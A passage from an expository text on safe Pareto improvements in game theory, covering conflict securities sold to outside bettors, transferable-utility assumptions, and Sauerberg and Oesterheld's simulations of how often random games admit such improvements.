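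The sale must not influence how the players choose their tokens, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld make three assumptions to ensure this.

Before the sale, the players commit only to the token game. Otherwise, they could raise the price by committing to strategies that make a clash more likely.

The players also learn nothing about each other from the price, because an escrow agent can hold the money and keep the price secret until the game is over. A player who saw a high price would learn that the bettor expects a clash, and might become more cautious.

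The last assumption is that the bettor has no contact with the players beyond buying the security. Otherwise the bettor, who profits from conflict, could bribe a player to cause it. Suppose that in Symmetric Chicken Player 1 is about to choose Dare and Player 2 Swerve, for payoffs of 5 and 1 before the proceeds. If Player 2 switched to Dare, Player 2's payoff would fall by 10 and the bettor would gain 24. A bribe of 15 would therefore leave both of them better off, while Player 1 would lose 14.

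This problem also arises in the economic theory of teams, where an outsider can be useful for taking money that the members should not keep. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, argued that free riding gives a firm's principal a role in running incentive schemes that do not balance the budget. But according to *Third-Party Budget Breakers and Side-Contracting in Team Production*, bringing in a third party does not help if side contracts can influence how people behave under the main contract. Although those schemes are meant to change behaviour and the security is meant to leave it unchanged, a secret deal with the outsider can defeat the purpose of either.

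The bettor does make the payments easier to enforce. The holder of the security loses money if the players cancel a payment, and so has a reason to enforce it, whereas nobody has a reason to enforce the coin toss in the Seaway Dispute.

If no outsider is willing to put odds on the outcome, two groups of players with separate games can swap securities, which requires no forecast. For example, two pairs might each play Symmetric Chicken and agree that a pair that clashes pays 24 to the other. If both clash, the payments cancel and everybody ends up with 3 instead of −9. Each pair's gain depends only on what the other pair does, so it does not affect how they play their own game. The gain is now uncertain, but a group can never lose from the swap, and it gains whenever the other group fails to reach its highest total.

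### What the payments take for granted

Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players can transfer utility without loss, at a constant rate and without any limit on their budgets. Such assumptions have a long history in the theory of coalitions, and Kaneko and Wooders, in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, set out what they involve. If a player receives outcome x and an extra amount of money ξ, its utility has to take the form

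U_i(x, ξ) = u_i(x) + ξ.

The difference between u_i(x) and u_i(y) is then the amount that player i would pay to have x instead of y, and this amount cannot depend on how rich the player is. Kaneko and Wooders treat the formula as a reasonable approximation when payments are small compared with incomes. If the players face lotteries, they also have to be risk-neutral about money, so that they value a gamble at its average payout.

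According to Kaneko and Wooders, the sum of the players' payoffs only measures what they would pay, and it is a misunderstanding to read it as a comparison of how much different people enjoy things. The sum does require a common unit, though. Doubling all of Player 2's payoffs in Asymmetric Chicken would make no difference to plain tokens or burning, because each player's payoffs can be rescaled separately under isomorphism. With payments, the doubling would give (Swerve, Dare) the highest total, 11, and the old token game would no longer be the right one.

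Losing part of a payment in transfer can make a safe map unsafe. In Chicken with Concede, Player 1 pays 5 when the tokens match (Swerve, Dare). If a tenth of that payment were lost, Player 2 would receive 4.5, less than its default of 5.

Budget limits are a bigger problem for the security, because the largest payments are due after the worst outcomes. Suppose each player in Symmetric Chicken can pay at most 6 instead of 12. A token clash then leaves each with −3 before the proceeds from selling the security, so daring is less risky than in the default game. A player dares by default if it thinks the other will dare with probability below 1/6, but in the token game it dares if that probability is below 1/3. If both players put the probability at 1/4, they would swerve by default and get 3 each, but they clash in the token game. The security would have to sell for at least 12 to make up for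 this, and it pays out only 12 even when they clash.

They could restore the −9 by tossing a coin after a token clash to decide whether to crash or swerve, and paying 6 each either way. The game would again match the original, but the security would pay 12 instead of 24, and half the clashes would end in a real crash.

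## How often randomly generated games admit an improvement

Players can use the existence theorems to check whether a particular game admits an SPI, but the theorems don't show how common such games are. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose judging each kind of commitment by how often it makes an SPI possible in randomly generated games.

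### The experiment

They generated 50,000 two-player games at each size from 3×3 to 9×9, or 350,000 in all. They drew every payoff independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, removed strictly dominated actions until none remained, and then looked for SPIs under eight kinds of commitment:

- a simple agreement on one fixed lottery over outcomes, with or without payments between the players;
- token games that the players play themselves, either plain, with burning or with payments;
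- utility-function SPIs, either in their basic form, with duplicated actions (so that representatives can value two copies of the same action differently) or with payments.

The search for utility-function SPIs is NP-complete, but an ordinary depth-first search was fast enough for games of this size. The main run took about 17 hours on a laptop.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld left out 2×2 games because, with continuous payoffs, such a game either has no dominated actions or reduces to a single outcome. When there is only one default outcome, a fixed agreement can achieve anything that tokens can. This reasoning doesn't fully apply to payments, since Asymmetric Chicken, a 2×2 game without dominated actions, has an SPI with payments.

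To measure the size of an improvement, they treated all outcomes of the reduced game as equally likely and calculated the largest increase in the players' expected total payoff that any SPI could achieve. This increase depends on a forecast of how the reduced game will be played, although an SPI's safety does not. In the Demand Game, treating outcomes as equally likely gives war a probability of 1/4, so the DL–RL instructions raise the two countries' expected total payoff by 8/4 = 2. Under Chicken's random equilibrium, the increase is only 8/16 = 1/2.

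### The results

| Kind of commitment | Games with an SPI | Games where only one player can gain | Mean gain | Games with an SPI under mixed dominance | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 7.5% | 0 | 0.044 | 10.0% | 33% |
| Simple, with payments | 10.1% | 0 | 0.050 | 13.8% | 36% |
| Plain tokens | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0.046 | 13.5% | 49% |
| Tokens with burning | 10.6% | 2.6% | 0.049 | 16.4% | 54% |
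| Tokens with payments | 46.3% | 33.0% | 0.151 | 51.6% | 11% |
| Utility-function | 6.4% | 0 | 0.042 | 8.5% | 32% |
| Utility-function, duplicated actions | 7.4% | 0 | 0.048 | 9.5% | 28% |
| Utility-function, with payments | 12.1% | 0 | 0.053 | 18.1% | 50% |

The first three columns of figures use ordinary strict dominance. With so many games, sampling error is negligible; the 95 per cent interval for tokens with payments is 46.2 to 46.5 per cent. Payoffs drawn from a normal distribution gave similar results.

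Plain tokens add little to what a simple agreement can achieve. Every simple SPI is also available as a token game with a single outcome, and straight-line maps raise the share of randomly generated games that admit an improvement by only 1.5 percentage points.

The mean gains appear to count games without an SPI as zero. If so, the average gain in the games where each method works is about 0.33 for tokens with payments and about 0.58 for simple agreements. For comparison, the two payoffs of a randomly chosen outcome add up to 1 on average. Sauerberg and Oesterheld counted any gain above one billionth as an improvement, so the existence rates include very small improvements.

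The simulations did not cover selling a security to an outside bettor, because theory already shows that this almost always works. With continuous payoffs, it fails only if the game reduces to a single outcome and that outcome has the highest total payoff in the full game. The simulations also did not cover tokens with reassigned utilities, which fail only if every possible default outcome is Pareto-optimal. That is rare in a random game with more than a few outcomes left.

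### Why payments do so well

Most of the success of tokens with payments does not depend on dominance. Suppose a random game has no dominated actions. One outcome has the highest total payoff, and ties have probability zero. By the existence theorem for payments, an SPI exists if that outcome also gives one of the players that player's highest payoff. (The lowest payoff would do too, but this hardly ever happens.)

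A short calculation shows how likely this is. Take a game with N outcomes, and suppose that one of them falls short of the maximum payoff of 1 by x for Player 1 and by y for Player 2. If x + y is at most 1, any other given outcome has a higher total or a higher payoff for Player 1 with probability x + y²/2. The probability that the same outcome comes first on both counts is therefore about

N ∫∫ (1 − x − y²/2)^(N−1) dx dy ≈ √(π/2N).

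An n×n game has N = n² outcomes, so this is roughly 1.25/n. Player 2 has the same chance, and one outcome is best for both players with probability 1/n². The probability of an SPI is then about

2.5/n − 1/n².

The calculation gives about 27 per cent for 9×9 games and an average of 43 per cent over the seven sizes. That average is close to the 46 per cent in the experiment, even though the calculation ignores dominance.

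The same reasoning explains why so many of these SPIs help only one player. If the outcome with the highest total is Player 1's best but lies in the middle of Player 2's range, Player 1 gets the whole gain, as in Asymmetric Chicken. Such one-sided cases make up 33 per cent of all games and 71 per cent of the games in which tokens with payments succeed. Player 1 can't safely share the gain by paying Player 2 a flat fee. The outcome with the highest total cannot improve, so the fee would leave Player 1 worse off whenever play reached it.

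If we count only games in which both players can gain, the rate for tokens with payments falls to 13.3 per cent, only slightly above the 12.1 per cent for utility-function SPIs with payments and the 10.1 per cent for simple agreements with payments. As the theory predicts, burning does not increase the share of such games. Both players can gain in almost exactly 8 per cent of games with or without it.

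Payments also increase the conflict over which SPI to choose. When the players' favourite utility-function SPIs differ and there are no payments, a player who accepts the other's favourite gets on average 46 per cent of its own largest possible gain. With payments, that average falls to 7 per cent.

### Larger games have fewer dominated actions

The other kinds of commitment depend heavily on dominated actions, which become scarce as random games grow. Alon, Rudov and Yariv (2021) study this scarcity in *Dominance Solvability in Random Games*. If the opponent has n actions, a given action strictly dominates another given action with probability 1/2ⁿ.

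Counting both players, a 3×3 game has 12 pairs of actions in which the first might dominate the second. Each does so with probability 1/8, so there are 1.5 cases of dominance on average. A 9×9 game has 144 such pairs, but the probability for each is only 1/512, so the average falls to 0.28 and at least 72 per cent of random 9×9 games have no dominated actions. In simulations by Alon and colleagues, fewer than 5 per cent of square games reduced to a single outcome when each player had seven or more actions. The outside-bettor scheme therefore works in more than 95 per cent of games of those sizes, provided someone is willing to bet.

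In games without dominated actions, a plain token game or a simple agreement can help only if one outcome is best for both players. The probability of that is 1/9 for a random 3×3 payoff table and 1/81 for a 9×9 one. Basic utility-function SPIs do not exist in games without dominated actions, even with payments. The rates for these kinds of commitment must therefore fall towards zero as n grows in n×n games. The rate for tokens with payments should also fall, but more slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/n.

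The percentages in the table thus depend on the range of game sizes in the experiment. Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe their upper limit of 9×9 as essentially arbitrary. They avoided much larger games partly to save time and partly because fewer of them reduce.

They also tested only games in which both players have the same number of actions, and lopsided games behave differently. If one player has 2 actions and the other has 100, Alon and colleagues' formula implies that on average only about five of the 100 survive the first round of elimination. The many dominated actions might give token games more outcomes to draw on. But they would rarely help with utility-function SPIs, which require at least two players to have dominated actions, because a player with two actions almost never has a dominated one when the opponent has 100.

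### Dominance by mixtures

Sauerberg and Oesterheld repeated the analysis on the same games with the stronger assumption that also removes actions dominated by mixtures. The share of games with an SPI rose by 11 to 54 per cent of its previous level, depending on the kind of commitment. (The main text of their paper gives the largest increase as 53.4 per cent, but their detailed results give 54.07.) The relative increase was smallest for tokens with payments, which fits with their weaker dependence on dominance.

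An increase was likely but not guaranteed, because removing more actions can also remove an SPI. The following game is an example:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 4, 4 | 0, 1 |
| **M** | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

No single action dominates another here, so under ordinary dominance all six outcomes might occur. An agreement to play (T, L), which is best for both players, is then a simple SPI. But tossing a coin between T and M gives the row player an average of 2 against L and 1.5 against R, while B gives only 1 against either. Once B is removed, L dominates R, and then T dominates M. Under the stronger assumption, the players are therefore certain to reach (T, L) without an agreement, and no improvement is possible.

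The higher rates also depend on stronger assumptions about the players. Alon and colleagues analysed an experiment with random 3×3 games and found that people were roughly twice as likely to play a dominated action when only a mixture of actions dominated it as when a single action did.

### Random payoffs and real conflicts

Real conflicts do not have independent random payoffs. In *Run the GAMUT*, Nudelman, Wortman and colleagues collected 122 kinds of games from several decades of research, including arms races, price competition and Chicken. They found that drawing payoffs uniformly at random has zero probability of producing a game of any of these kinds. This is a weaker objection to random games than it seems, because a definition may require exact symmetry, and a slightly uneven game of Chicken can easily arise by chance. But Nudelman and colleagues also showed that the speed of standard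 algorithms varied enormously between kinds of games of the same size, and that results on random games could be a poor guide to results on other kinds.

Exact ties also matter for SPIs. If two sides dispute a fixed prize, every peaceful division may have the same total payoff, as in the Demand Game. Payments then achieve nothing. Random payoffs never produce such ties, so the 46 per cent rate is a poor guide to disputes of this kind.

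An approximate tie would not help much either, and in such cases the size of the gain is more informative than whether an SPI exists. If Player 1 in Symmetric Chicken values winning at 5.01 instead of 5, an SPI with payments exists, but it raises Player 1's payoff from a crash by less than 0.04, from −9 to about −8.97.

Other features of real conflicts could make SPIs more common than in the experiment. In both the Demand Game of Oesterheld and Conitzer and the Seaway Dispute of Sauerberg and Oesterheld, the improvements rely on actions that are bad for the country that takes them but good for the other country. When payoffs are drawn independently at random, an action that is bad for the player who takes it is no more likely than any other to be good for the opponent.

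The correlation between the two players' payoffs makes an even larger difference. Nudelman and colleagues include a family of random games in which researchers can set this correlation. At −1, one player's gain is always the other's loss, and no SPI is possible under any of the eight kinds of commitment. At +1, the players always agree about which outcome is best, so a simple SPI exists unless dominance alone already leads them to that outcome. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's experiments correspond to a correlation of zero, and a different correlation could have produced rates anywhere from zero to nearly 100 per cent.

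Alon and colleagues compared random 3×3 games with 86 symmetric ones from six laboratory experiments, and found that fewer actions were dominated in the laboratory games. This suggests that fewer of the laboratory games admit improvements through the kinds of commitment that rely on dominance. However, experimenters may avoid games with obviously bad options because such games make dull experiments, so the laboratory games may not resemble disputes outside the laboratory.

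The number of dominated actions also depends on which options the analyst includes in the payoff table. It is natural to leave out options that nobody would choose, but an SPI often requires those options. An analyst who left disarmament out of the Demand Game as too unrealistic would have been left with ordinary Chicken and found no utility-function SPI.
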